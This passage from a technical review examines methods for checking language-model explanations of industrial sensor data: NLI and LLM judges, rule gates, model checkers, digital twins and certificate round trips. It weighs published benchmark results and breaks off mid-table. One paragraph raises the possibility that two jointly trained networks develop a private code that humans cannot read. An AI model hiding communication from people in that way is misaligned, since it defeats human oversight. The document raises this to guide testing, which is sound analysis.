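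A higher threshold rejects more unsupported sentences, but also more supported ones. Choosing a good threshold requires telemetry sentences that experts have already labelled. Shyalika and colleagues took 0.80 from "prior empirical evaluations". They used 0.6 for a spot check of their knowledge graph, and 92% of 50 relationships passed. Their pass rates for explanations would presumably have been higher at 0.6.

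The network learns what counts as entailment from everyday English sentence pairs labeled by human annotators. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this "entailment by democracy", because an inference counts as valid if people commonly accept it. Annotators without engineering knowledge might well accept the inference that a noisy pump has a worn bearing.

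NLI models also take shortcuts. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), leading models can change their verdict when a text is paraphrased. Earlier studies it cites found that models relied on words shared by the two texts, or scored well when given only one of them. Reliance on shared words is a particular risk when the evidence includes an FMEA table, because a sentence about "sustained high discharge pressure" shares its words with the table whether or not the machine has that problem.

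### Why telemetry is difficult to check as text

Checking many true sentences about telemetry requires arithmetic. A checker has to subtract and divide before it can accept "pressure was five standard deviations above average". It also has to recognise that 1.2 bar and 120 kilopascals are the same pressure. An NLI model has no calculator and processes 124.67 as a few text tokens.

Much of the evidence on numerical errors comes from general language models, so it applies to NLI models only indirectly. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4, which is now old, were weak at basic arithmetic and at comparing numbers. A 2026 survey, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, still lists sensitivity to irrelevant numbers among current models' failures.

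The scoring program can also make mistakes. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) posed 1,000 problems to several models in a standard notation and again in others. A strict answer-reading program marked 4,250 answers wrong in scientific notation after marking their standard-notation counterparts right. An audit found that most of these answers were correct.

Input length is another problem. The network behind roberta-large-mnli accepts about 512 tokens, but a single 60-second cycle of the hydraulic rig in the IndustryAssetEQA study has 43,680 readings, so the checker has to work from a summary. Larger models accept much longer inputs but can still misread them. *SciTrek* (2025), which tests numerical reasoning over long scientific articles, examined the reasoning of three models. The models typically planned correctly, but they often miscounted and then reasoned correctly from the wrong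 count.

A missing baseline is hard to detect because nothing in the input shows that it is missing. Adding the line "No healthy baseline is available" to the evidence might help and would be easy to test.

Finally, a sentence that combines several claims, such as "Mean pressure was 124.67, so a discharge valve has stuck", gets only one probability. Logically, the sentence can't be more probable than its least probable claim, but nothing in the network enforces this. Splitting the text helps, though it can remove context. For example, "This points to a stuck valve" can't be checked without the sentence before it.

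### Judges that work from the raw readings

An LLM judge receives the evidence, the explanation and a rubric, and gives a score, often with a reason. Unlike an NLI model, it can follow detailed instructions about hedges or missing baselines. It also costs more to run, its scores can vary between runs, and it can favour good prose. *AnomalyJev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of industrial video in which a GPT-4o judge favoured fluent explanations that were factually wrong.

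Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) tested in *TSQueryBench* whether judges can check explanations directly against numbers. They generated 500 artificial series of 100 to 500 readings, with features such as a spike or a change in variability. For each series, a program wrote a correct explanation, one with its numbers shifted by up to 15%, and one that was wrong. Six models then wrote their own explanations, picked the best of the program's three, and labelled each of those separately as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The table gives the share each model got right.

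| Model | Writing an explanation | Picking the best of three | Labelling one explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Random guessing | about 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models judge explanations far more reliably than they write them. The comparison is uneven, because guessing earns a third of the marks for judging and almost none for writing. Claude 3 Haiku did barely better than guessing at judging, and LLaMA 3.1 8B did worse.

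Even the better scores may be too high. The correct explanations follow a fixed template, while the wrong ones are deliberately wordy and hedged, so a judge could identify some wrong explanations by style. Running the judges without the series would show how many they can identify this way. On the other hand, these models are small or old by the standards of December 2026, and a current model that can run code could calculate a standard deviation instead of estimating it from a list of numbers.

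### How to tell whether a judge works

Researchers usually validate a judge by having people rate a sample of the same explanations and comparing the ratings. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, did this for explanations of software failures. Twelve people with a software background and three models (gpt-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast) marked the same 24 explanations as pass or fail on four criteria.

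| Criterion | Share that judges passed | Judges' agreement with human labels | Agreement if a judge passed everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifies the problem | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Suggests a usable next step | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Is brief | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Porbeck and colleagues consider the judges a reliable proxy for people on the first three criteria. But a program that passed everything would have agreed with people at least as often as the judges did, as the last column (the share of human labels that were "pass") shows. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published shares, is between −0.02 and 0.16 for every judge and criterion, and about zero for all three judges on the causal chain.

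This doesn't prove that the judges are bad, because the sample can't show whether they would catch an explanation that most human raters thought had the wrong cause. The published figures imply that the sample contained none, since at least half of the raters passed each of the 24 explanations on the first three criteria.

Better evidence comes from the next step, in which models tried to repair the software using the explanations. Each explanation's total score combined the judges' marks with two mechanical checks. In one set of DeepSeek-V3.2's attempts, repairs succeeded 89% of the time with explanations in the top quarter by score, 34% with those in the bottom quarter, and 50% with no explanation. Part of this gap may arise because easy bugs are easier to both explain and fix. A plant could run a similar test by recording whether each explanation's suggested repair solved the problem.

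Researchers can also insert errors and count how many a judge finds. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) placed 60 misstated rules in engineering derivations that ended in correct answers. Each of four judges labelled at most about a third of them as errors. This is worrying for plant explanations, since a correct diagnosis can also rest on bad physics. A judge did better at an easier task, in which it received the correct intermediate values and decided whether a derivation reached them. When it ruled that a value had been reached, experts agreed in 83 of 98 readings.

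### A judge for computer-attack investigations

Security logs, like telemetry, are long, written by machines and hard to interpret. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditBench, a benchmark built from the logs of Linux and Windows computers, with 36 attack scenarios and 15 harmless ones. Five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to find the attacks and explain their verdicts.

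Gemini 2.5 Pro condensed the researchers' records of what actually happened in each attack into a paragraph, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how far this paragraph entailed each explanation, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The explanations averaged 3.79 on the task of deciding whether an alert was a real attack, and between 4.23 and 4.64 on the three more detailed tasks.

Two authors rated 30 of the pairs by hand. The weighted kappa was 0.409 between the two people and 0.575 between the judge and their consensus, and the judge scored 0.2 points lower on average. The judge's higher kappa doesn't show that it rates better than a person, because a consensus is usually less noisy than one person's ratings. In both comparisons, 93.3% of scores were within a point of each other, which is easy to achieve when most scores are near the top of the scale. The 0.2-point offset matters little for ranking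 models with the same judge, but it would matter for a pass mark of 4.

The judge compared explanations with the paragraph, not with the log, so it could not confirm a detail that the paragraph left out and could mark it down even if it was true.

More importantly, the entailment scores cover only attacks that a model correctly found, so their average leaves out the explanations with the most serious overclaims. In the larger of the two datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 harmless stretches of log as attacks, and nobody scored its explanations for these. Anand and colleagues read the explanations for 19 false alarms that at least four models shared, and 18 relied heavily on suspicious-looking names. One model called a scheduled task named "clear_logs" the "most damning evidence".

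Leaving out missed attacks also distorts the ranking of models. On the preprocessed logs, Llama 4 Maverick found three of the seven data thefts and had an average explanation score of 5.00 for this task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found all seven and averaged 4.00. Llama's score may be higher partly because it explained only the easier cases.

### Extracting claims and comparing them with a known defect

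Wang and colleagues use a language model only to identify the claims in an explanation, then score those claims with a fixed rule. Their system, AnomalyJev, scores explanations of product photographs for which the true defect type and position are known. A small model with 0.8 billion parameters receives the explanation and a list of multiple-choice questions, but not the photograph or the right answer. It identifies whether the explanation claims there is a defect, which type it names and which cells of a three-by-three grid it mentions. A program then compares these claims with the known defect.

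Faithfulness is 0 if the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is right, it is 1 with no wrong details, 0.5 with one and 0.25 with two. Completeness for a defective product is 0.5 for the right verdict plus 0.25 each for the right type and location. Suppose a part has a crack at the top left:

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "There is a crack at the top left." | 1.00 | 1.00 |
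| "There is a scratch at the top left." | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| "There is a defect." | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "There is no defect." | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Two experts, both authors of the paper, rated 440 explanations for faithfulness. The rank correlation between AnomalyJev's scores and theirs was about 0.94, where 1 means the same order. The best judge models reached 0.97, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about 150 times as much to run as AnomalyJev. Giving a judge the right answer made a large difference to its agreement with the experts. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached only about 0.53 with the photograph and a one-line prompt, but 0.94 when it extracted claims for the fixed rule.

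The 0.94 correlation is for all 440 explanations, half of which concern products without a defect, where the verdict alone decides the score. For physical defects such as cracks, the correlation was 0.72. The experts also followed instructions similar to the program's rule, such as always giving a wrong verdict the lowest rating. Their agreement with the program shows that it reads explanations well, but not that the rule measures everything an inspector cares about.

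The experts were told not to count speculation about causes or consequences, such as "may cause a short circuit", as an invented detail. The program also has no question about causes. An explanation could therefore identify the right crack, overclaim by inventing a cause for it, and lose no marks.

The same design could work for telemetry when engineers have injected a known fault. The questions would be about which sensor, component and time an explanation names. An explanation would lose marks for a false cause only if someone had recorded the true cause and written a question about it.

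### IBM's Condition Insight Agent

The most extensive industrial case is the Condition Insight Agent, which IBM has deployed in maintenance software. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system explains an asset's condition and recommends maintenance. It uses work orders, alerts, FMEA knowledge and meter readings taken at fairly long intervals, rather than live telemetry.

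Ordinary software first turns these sources into a structured evidence packet. For a gauge such as a thermometer, it calculates the average and spread and marks unusual values and sudden changes. For a counter such as running hours, it calculates the increase between readings and marks resets, abnormal rates and long flat periods. It also summarises past work orders and matches their wording to known failure mechanisms.

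A language model then receives the packet and writes insights and recommendations. It also assigns the asset one of three conditions: "Normal", "Needs attention" or "Not enough data".

The next step is what O'Donncha and colleagues call a verification loop. A separate program applies fixed rules to the same evidence, such as the number of overdue work orders, and assigns its own condition. The developers use disagreements between the two conditions to find reasoning errors and improve the prompt. O'Donncha and colleagues also write that the loop suppresses unsupported conclusions, but the comparison they describe covers only the overall condition. An explanation with the correct condition, "Needs attention", could therefore pass even if it gives the wrong component as the cause.

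The deployment covered about 1,500 assets of 16 classes at 14 sites. The system labelled a "substantial portion" of assets "Not enough data", which is reassuring because it could easily have guessed instead. Practitioners estimated that they need 20 to 30 minutes to gather and review one asset's records by hand, while the system writes its summary in 15 to 30 seconds. That comparison leaves out the time needed to check the summary.

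Practitioners could override the system, and did so mainly because of local knowledge or pending changes in operation. O'Donncha and colleagues don't report how many overrides there were or how often they proved right. An override based on local knowledge may also mean that the packet was missing something, and no check against the packet can reveal that gap.

For the main evaluation, the open model GPT-OSS wrote the explanations and Claude Sonnet 4 judged them.

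| Input | Prompt | Unsupported claim rate | Highly specific statements | Condition matches rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw data | Simple | 0.214 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Work orders and asset profile | Simple | 0.007 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Full packet | Simple | 0.003 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Work orders and asset profile | Constrained | 0.002 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Full packet | Constrained | 0.008 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

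The unsupported claim rate falls from 0.214 with raw data to 0.003 with the full packet, and O'Donncha and colleagues attribute the fall to the packet. Part of it may instead come from the scoring method. The judge is instructed to use only the structured packet as evidence, and the paper defines a claim as unsupported if nothing in the structured evidence corresponds to it. For example, if the raw records include a technician's note about a leaking seal but the packet gives only the number of repairs, a model with the raw data could mention the leak correctly and still be scored as making an unsupported claim.

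The judging therefore probably penalises the raw-data condition, by an unknown amount. The specificity score has the same problem, because it rewards links to items in the packet. The match with the rules doesn't depend on the judge, and on that measure raw data did almost as well as the full packet (0.68 against 0.70). That measure is coarse, though, and raw data may still cause real errors, for instance if a model mistakes a counter for a gauge. A fairer evaluation would judge both sets of explanations against the raw records and the packet together.

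The 0.003 rate is also lenient, because the judge scores each statement's factuality from 1 to 3 and only a 1 counts as unsupported. Statements that are partly supported but "extend beyond the data" get a 2, though that description is close to the definition of an overclaim. The constrained prompt, which resembles the deployed system more closely, has a rate of 0.008 with the full packet. O'Donncha and colleagues don't report how many assets or statements these rates cover, so the differences between 0.002 and 0.008 could be due to chance.

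They also report no human validation of the judge. A second judge, GPT-4.1, gave higher scores for support and specificity but showed the same trends. If both judges used the same packet, their agreement can't rule out bias from the packet.

### Where experts are still needed

Automatic scores are good enough for some jobs, such as comparing two versions of a prompt or selecting explanations for a person to read. The comparison works only if both versions and the scorer use the same evidence. Ordinary code can check copied readings, dates and fault labels, so these hardly need a judge.

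A published overclaim rate requires more, because a judge misses some overclaims and flags some sound explanations. If experts have measured both kinds of error, one can correct the rate:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 4% of all explanations and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. If it detects 90% of overclaims, about 3% of the explanations actually overclaim. If it detects only a third, as the best judge did with the planted errors in Gull and colleagues' test, about 9% do.

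Measuring a judge's detection rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 known overclaims. If 2% of explanations contain overclaims, experts would have to read about 5,000 to find that many. It takes less work to plant overclaims by strengthening claims in sound explanations, for example by changing "may be stuck" to "is stuck". Planted overclaims may be easier to spot than natural ones, so experts should still read a random sample of explanations, including some that the judge passed.

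For diagnoses, causes and recommended actions, experts also have to set the standard that the judge applies. For example, someone who knows the machine must decide which signs would establish that a valve is stuck.

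## Checking explanations with rules, simulators and model checkers

An LLM judge can miss an overclaim or reject a sound explanation, but ordinary programs can check some properties of an explanation exactly. One program might look up whether a number occurs in the evidence set, though this wouldn't detect errors in the evidence. Another might calculate from a formal model of the machine whether an action can lead to an unsafe state. Because this calculation doesn't use the evidence, it would accept a correct guess that the evidence doesn't support.

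### Six rules and a template

In the system that Klymenko published in November 2026, detectors decide whether the process, the instrument or the data path caused an unusual reading, or they leave the cause undetermined. A language model running locally receives the decision, its evidence and a list of permitted next checks, and writes a short explanation. The operator sees this text only if it passes six rules:

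1. Format: the reply has the required fields.
2. Cause: the stated cause is the one the detectors chose.
3. Numbers: every number in the explanation occurs in the supplied facts, allowing for rounding.
4. Next check: the recommended check is on the list for that cause.
5. Contradiction: no sentence asserts a different cause, judged by a list of phrases.
6. Length: the explanation has at most 80 words.

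A number *x* written with *d* decimal places passes the number rule if the facts contain some number *a* such that

|*x* − *a*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

If the facts contain 4.23, the rule allows the model to write 4.23, 4.2 or 4, but not 4.3. The rule ignores units, so "4.23 °C" would pass even if the 4.23 in the facts meant 4.23 times the sensor's noise.

Each rule gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the gate multiplies the results:

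*G* = *R*₁ × *R*₂ × *R*₃ × *R*₄ × *R*₅ × *R*₆

The operator sees the model's text if *G* = 1. If *G* = 0, or if the call to the model fails, the operator sees the template. The template always passes, so the operator can never see text that breaks a rule, however bad the model is. The template appeared within 10.3 seconds in all 40 simulated server failures.

Four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters each explained the 260 simulated incidents. One model did so twice, through different software, bringing the total to 1,300 explanations. Of these, 1,296 passed and the other four lacked a closing brace. The prompt gave the models the rules, so the high pass rate mainly shows that they could follow instructions. A model can also pass by writing very little. Llama 3.2, the smallest, quoted a measurement from the evidence in 14% of its explanations, compared with 65% for the largest, Qwen2.5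 32B.

To find out what the rules let through, Klymenko personally rated 50 accepted explanations. Of these, 46 were faithful to the evidence and 5 contained an unsupported claim (one explanation counted as both). The 95% interval for the rate of unsupported claims is about 4% to 21%. Four of the five came from Qwen2.5 7B, which wrote 20 of the 50, so the rate would depend on which model a plant used. In three of them, the model correctly blamed the instrument but described growing noise as a constant offset, which the rules accepted because they check the cause but not the mechanism.

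This count is also lenient. Klymenko noted ten more problems without rating those explanations unfaithful. Seven explanations named one kind of data corruption where the evidence listed three possibilities. Two gave the detectors' 40-second decision time as how long a reading had been stuck. One named the sensor as the cause when the detectors had not determined one. All ten claim more than the evidence supports. Counting them would raise the rate to 15 in 50, or 30%, with an interval of 19% to 44%. A second rater, preferably one who hadn't built the system, might use yet another threshold.

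### Faithful to a wrong decision

The rules can't catch a wrong decision by the detectors, so explanations that repeated the 26 wrong decisions passed. A few of these decisions were "undetermined", which is unhelpful but not false. In the other cases, the operator received an explanation that followed from its evidence set but was false about the plant.

Better detectors would not solve all of this. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026), the earlier paper on the detectors, proves that one sensor's readings can't always reveal why they changed. When the data path is healthy, a reading is the sum of the true value, the sensor's bias and random noise. A slow rise in the true temperature can therefore produce exactly the same distribution of readings as a constant temperature with a bias that grows at the same rate,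 so no test on the readings can tell the two cases apart.

The benchmark results agree with the proof. With one channel, the detectors attributed only 2 of the 207 sensor drifts they detected to the instrument. With a second channel that measured how fast the true value was changing, they attributed 198 of 213 correctly. The 26 wrong decisions include 20 about instruments, and the sample also contained 20 drifts, so these are probably the same incidents.

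In such a case, "the process changed" is an overclaim if only the readings count as evidence, but not if the detectors' decision counts too, as it does in Klymenko's facts. Across the synthetic benchmark, the detectors' "process" verdicts were correct 75.4% of the time with one channel and 97.3% with two. An operator would benefit from a warning that a drifting sensor would produce the same readings, but the contradiction rule might reject that warning because it mentions another cause.

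The language models were less accurate than the detectors when they made the decision themselves. Given the detectors' evidence without the verdict, the four models identified 47% to 59% of the causes correctly, compared with 90% for the detectors. Given only the raw readings, they identified 5% to 41%, and two of them attributed nearly every incident to the instrument. Qwen2.5 7B corrected 9 of the detectors' 26 errors but gave a different answer in 89 of the 234 cases the detectors got right. These are small models from 2024, and Klymenko didn't test larger hosted ones, so a current frontier model might do much better.

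Rules that connect several sensors can supply some of the missing information. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Detect First, Explain Later*, use such rules to detect attacks on industrial control systems. One rule requires the inflow to a tank to match the change in its level. A drifting level sensor would break this rule, but a real rise in level would not. GPT-5-mini then explains the alarm and has to cite the identifiers of the broken rules. The operator can use the identifiers to trace the explanation to specific rules, but a mismatch between inflow and level could equally come from the flow meter, the level sensor or a leak.

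### Model checking as an oracle

Detecting a false claim about a machine requires getting the right answer from somewhere other than the explanation's evidence. A program called a model checker can calculate that answer from a formal model, which lists the system's possible states and the probability of moving between them under each action. The program works through every state the system can reach.

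Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, use one called Storm to test language models that explain the decisions of automatic controllers. For each state *s*, Storm calculates:

- *V*(*s*), the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal;
- *Q*(*s*, *a*), the same probability if the controller first takes action *a* and then acts as well as possible;
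- *D*(*s*), the lowest achievable probability of ending up in an unsafe state.

An explanation such as "opening the gate was the only safe choice" depends on facts like these. Gross and Spieker therefore ask the language model about the facts directly:

| Query | Source of the right answer |
| --- | --- |
| How likely is success from this state? | *V* |
| Which action is best or worst, and how do all the actions rank? | *Q* |
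| Does this group contain a dead end, from which success is impossible? | States where *V* = 0 |
| Is this state a bottleneck that every successful run must pass through? | A second run that makes the state impossible to leave |
| Which of two states is more promising? | *V* for both |
| Which of two states is safer? | *D* for both |

Further queries ask whether a group of states contains a bottleneck and which of two states is a bottleneck. The tests used seven small environments, including puzzles, a job shop and a dam with random inflow, and favoured cases likely to be difficult. Average scores were 0.85 for Qwen3.5, 0.70 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.43 for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 0.51 for random answers. The hardest queries involved finding dead ends and naming the worst action.

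The dam is the most similar to a process plant. In the dam tests, Qwen3.5 named the best action in 95% of cases but picked the safer of two states in only 45%, which is close to chance. Those pairs were chosen for difficulty, but its accuracy was still only 55% on randomly chosen pairs. In the job shop, it reached 70% on the difficult pairs. A model may therefore recommend a good action for the dam without being able to explain correctly which situations are dangerous.

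The overall scores are less exact than the model checker's answers. According to the paper, a probability is correct only if it equals *V*, but random guesses scored between 0.45 and 0.75 on this query, so the scoring must give credit for answers close to *V*. In four environments, every score for the two comparisons of promise and safety is 0 or 1, even for random answers. This suggests that each comparison had only one test case there, yet these scores count as much towards the average as scores from 20 cases.

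A wrong answer also doesn't necessarily mean that the model overclaimed. The sample prompt in the paper describes a grid with an exit and a trap but gives no probabilities. If the prompt for the dam is similar, it may not contain enough information to work out the answer, and a model would be right to decline.

Gross and Spieker suggest that the results indicate how far to trust the same language models where no formal model exists. Passing these tests is at best a necessary condition for that trust, because they cover only short structured answers about ideal behaviour, not the longer explanations an operator would read.

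### Simulated plants

A large plant has too many states for a model checker to cover, but engineers can simulate individual possible futures. The risk simulator in the IndustryAssetEQA study only roughly approximates such a simulation, because it is a regression fitted to past episodes. A digital twin, which is a running simulation of a particular plant, can include the plant's physics.

*ADMITBench* (2026) describes several industrial systems that check a language model's proposed actions in this way, and offers a common format for evaluating such proposals. In *OperAItor* (2026), a digital twin of a simulated chemical plant projects each proposed action 30 minutes ahead. Under one test protocol with repeated intervention, GPT-5 nano had fewer plant stops with this check than with one that tested only whether the action could be carried out. Under a second protocol, several configurations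 gave similar results, and one set of checks increased the number of stops with Qwen3 8B.

The twin in these tests was a matched copy of the plant it was predicting. A real plant would differ from its twin, and this twin leaves out some known problems, such as liquid backing up in a distillation column. The check also assesses only the action a model proposes, not its explanation. If a model proposes reducing the heat for an entirely wrong reason, the proposal will still pass as long as reducing the heat is safe.

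### Translating a proof into English and back

Some verification programs produce a certificate, a record that another program can check, such as the sequence of states that leads to a violation. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) tested whether a language model can put certificates into English without changing the facts. Their certificates concern financial compliance, but the same kinds of proof exist for control software.

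One small neural network writes the explanation. A second network reads only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the certificate. A program then splits the original certificate *C* and the reconstruction *C′* into sets of facts, *F*(*C*) and *F*(*C′*), and compares them:

soundness = |*F*(*C*) ∩ *F*(*C′*)| ÷ |*F*(*C′*)|

completeness = |*F*(*C*) ∩ *F*(*C′*)| ÷ |*F*(*C*)|

Soundness is the share of reconstructed facts that were in the original, so it resembles claim precision. Completeness is the share of original facts that also appear in the reconstruction. Rodriguez and colleagues count an explanation as sound only if its reconstruction has no wrong facts.

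By this standard, 90.0% of the small network's 420 explanations were sound, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of language models, in which Claude Opus 4.5 did both jobs. But for some kinds of certificate, the small network made 37 attempts and a program kept the one whose reconstruction covered the most facts, while the language models had one attempt. With a single fixed setting, the small network's score was 61.7%.

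Rodriguez and colleagues call 90.0% a lower bound because the second network made mistakes on 3.6% of correct reference explanations. But that network may also inflate the figure by reconstructing the right certificate from a misleading explanation, and choosing among 37 attempts gives it more chances to do so.

Of the 42 unsound explanations, 20 named the right state but gave it the wrong role. Qwen2.5 7B made a similar error when it attributed a real duration of 40 seconds to something else. A comparison that records roles can catch this kind of error, but Klymenko's number rule can't.

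The formula for soundness still misses an important kind of overclaim. Suppose a certificate proves that a vessel's pressure stays below its limit for the next 11 steps, and contains six states plus the number 11. An explanation leaves out the number and claims that the pressure will stay below the limit, which turns a short-term guarantee into a permanent one. If the reconstruction contains only the six states, soundness is 6 ÷ 6, or 1.00, and completeness is 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. The formula could also miss an invented cause, because the second network can write only the kinds of fact that certificates contain.

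Two networks trained together might also develop a private code that people don't understand. When Rodriguez and colleagues shuffled the words of the explanations, the soundness rate fell from 61.7% to 6.2%, and they conclude that the second network reads the text. But shuffling would also break a private code that depended on word order, so this result doesn't rule one out. A reader trained separately would be a better test.

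### Right answers with impossible physics

A certificate already contains the correct steps, but a language model explaining a machine usually has to supply its own. *World Models in Words* (Bourigault, 2026) checks such steps in physics problems with pictures. The model has to state the initial situation, the change, the resulting situation and the answer. For a plant, a model might say that a half-open valve closes and the flow through it therefore rises. A checker can reject this without telemetry, because closing a valve doesn't increase the flow through it.

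Bourigault's checker tests whether the stated objects and quantities match the known scene, whether changes go in the direction the forces imply, whether the order of events makes sense, and whether the answer agrees with the steps. The main measure is:

hidden inconsistency = right answers with invalid steps ÷ all right answers

The rate was 18% for Claude Opus 4.7, 24% for GPT-5.5 and 42% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with four other models in between. Scoring only the answers would have marked all of these responses correct. The steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but an operator might still act on them.

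The exact rates are doubtful because the paper's main results and an appendix disagree. In the main results, 18% to 35% of the four closed models' right answers had invalid steps. The appendix, which checks steps using rules and an LLM judge together, reports that 79.1% of the same models' answers on the controlled diagrams were right but only 36.3% of their sets of steps were valid. Even if every valid set led to a right answer, at least 54% of the right answers must have had invalid steps. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a stricter checker in the appendix could be the reason.

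The rules alone miss many errors. They rely partly on lists of words, such as "rightward" and "leftward", and Bourigault calls them shallow. In a test with deliberately corrupted steps, they caught 45% of the errors from familiar families and 17% from families held back for testing. Adding the judge increased the number of errors found nearly sevenfold, but it also made the result depend on another language model. Bourigault also warns against treating verified steps as a safety certificate.

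### Deciding what to print

A report often contains both supported and unsupported claims, so rejecting the whole text can waste useful information. Konate, Akewar and colleagues (2026), in *REPORT-OPS*, instead label each claim in reports about a supercomputing centre, for example on why a machine was less busy than usual:

| Label | Treatment in the report |
| --- | --- |
| Supported | The claim appears as written. |
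| Qualified | The claim appears with its limitation. |
| Contradicted | The claim may appear only as a rejected alternative. |
| Unsupported | The system removes the claim. |

The labels depend on a written policy that lists the evidence each kind of claim needs. Blaming low demand, for instance, requires evidence that the job queue was short and that stronger explanations, such as an outage, have been ruled out. The system marks each required item as present, missing, invalid, conflicting or unavailable. "Invalid" covers records from the wrong period or machine. "Unavailable" means the source failed to respond, which the system never treats as evidence that nothing happened. A plant needs the same distinction, because an unreachable maintenance log doesn't show that nobody serviced the pump.

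Enforcing the evidence requirements raised the share of supported claims from 40.58% to 90.06%. It had much less effect on queries where the system should have qualified or withheld its answer. The system still gave an unqualified answer in 76.92% of these cases, compared with 82.05% without enforcement, a difference of about two answers out of 39 (13 queries for each of three language models). On 13 queries that asked for an explanation, the system's accuracy was 55.54%. Konate and colleagues wrote both the policy and the benchmark from one centre's records, so results might be worse at another site.

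### What each check lets through

| Check | What it guarantees | What it needs to know | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Klymenko's six rules | The text keeps the detectors' cause and uses only numbers from the facts | The detectors' decision, its evidence and suitable next checks | Wrong decisions, wrong mechanisms, numbers in the wrong role |
| Gross and Spieker's model checking | The reference answer is exact for the formal model | Every state, action and probability | Differences between the model and the plant, lucky guesses |
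| *OperAItor*'s digital twin | The action had an acceptable projected result | The plant's physics and current state | Wrong reasons for a safe action, faults outside the simulation |
| Rodriguez and colleagues' round trip | The reconstructed certificate matches the original | A certificate and a reliable reader | Dropped limits, claims that certificates can't express |
| Bourigault's step checks | The steps break none of the coded rules | The scene and the relevant physical laws | Consistent stories about events that never happened |
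| Konate and colleagues' claim labels | Claims that the checker labels unsupported stay out of the report | The evidence required for each kind of claim | Causes missing from the policy, wrong but valid-looking records |

Suppose a model explains the heated vessel like this: "The temperature has risen by 4.23 times the usual noise because scale on the heating coil lets more heat through." The number is right, but scale insulates a coil, so it would let less heat through. If the detectors attributed the change to the process, the sentence would probably pass the six rules. A round trip would recover the number and the decision but might lose the claim about scale. A step check could reject the sentence if it had a rule about scale and heat transfer. The claim labels could remove it if the policy required an inspection record. A model checker or digital twin could help only if its model included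 scale.

Somebody therefore has to anticipate scale and write it into the checker. Kampourakis and colleagues argue that this work can stay manageable because engineers can take many rules from existing piping diagrams, control logic and alarm settings. Engineers can also reuse one rule for a standard arrangement, such as a tank with a valve, throughout the plant. They still need to check reused rules against each machine, because a tank with an undocumented bypass pipe would break the rule even when nothing was wrong.

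## Experiments that show when models overclaim

To find out why a model overclaimed, researchers change one part of the task, such as the evidence or the wording of the request, and keep the rest the same, because a score for the finished explanation doesn't show the cause.

### More evidence or stricter instructions

The largest experiment of this kind, *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (May 2026), tests explanations of data about people rather than machines. The data come from three studies that tracked the sleep, activity and mood of American college students through phone sensors and questionnaires. The researchers picked days on which a student slept less, moved less or felt worse than usual. Three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-5-nano) then wrote 14,922 explanations of these days.

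The researchers call overclaiming "epistemic overreach" and divide it into five kinds, which their rubric covers with 16 yes-or-no items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, and scores run from 0 (no item flagged) to 1. The machine examples in this table are illustrative.

| Kind of overreach | Questions | Similar claim about a machine | Share flagged when models were simply asked for a cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
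| Causal attribution | 3 | Dirt got past the filter (nobody has inspected it) | 0.30 to 0.39 |
| Confidence | 3 | This is clearly a stuck valve | 0.23 to 0.26 |
| Diagnostic inference | 3 | The bearing is wearing (the record shows only a hot day) | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| Missing context | 3 | Nobody serviced the pump (the log is missing) | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Timing | 4 | The alarm caused a pressure rise that began before it | about 0 |

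The models usually described the unusual day correctly but then added a cause that the data didn't establish. The highest average for any dataset was 0.168, or about 2.7 faults per explanation.

Each model explained the same unusual day using three sets of evidence. The smallest set had only activity, sleep and mood. The next added signals such as phone use and conversation, and the largest also added context such as deadlines, location or the academic calendar. An "open" prompt asked what may have made the day unusual. A "bounded" prompt supplied the same data but told the model to stay within it, mention missing data, separate observation from inference and express uncertainty.

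| Change | Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open to bounded prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
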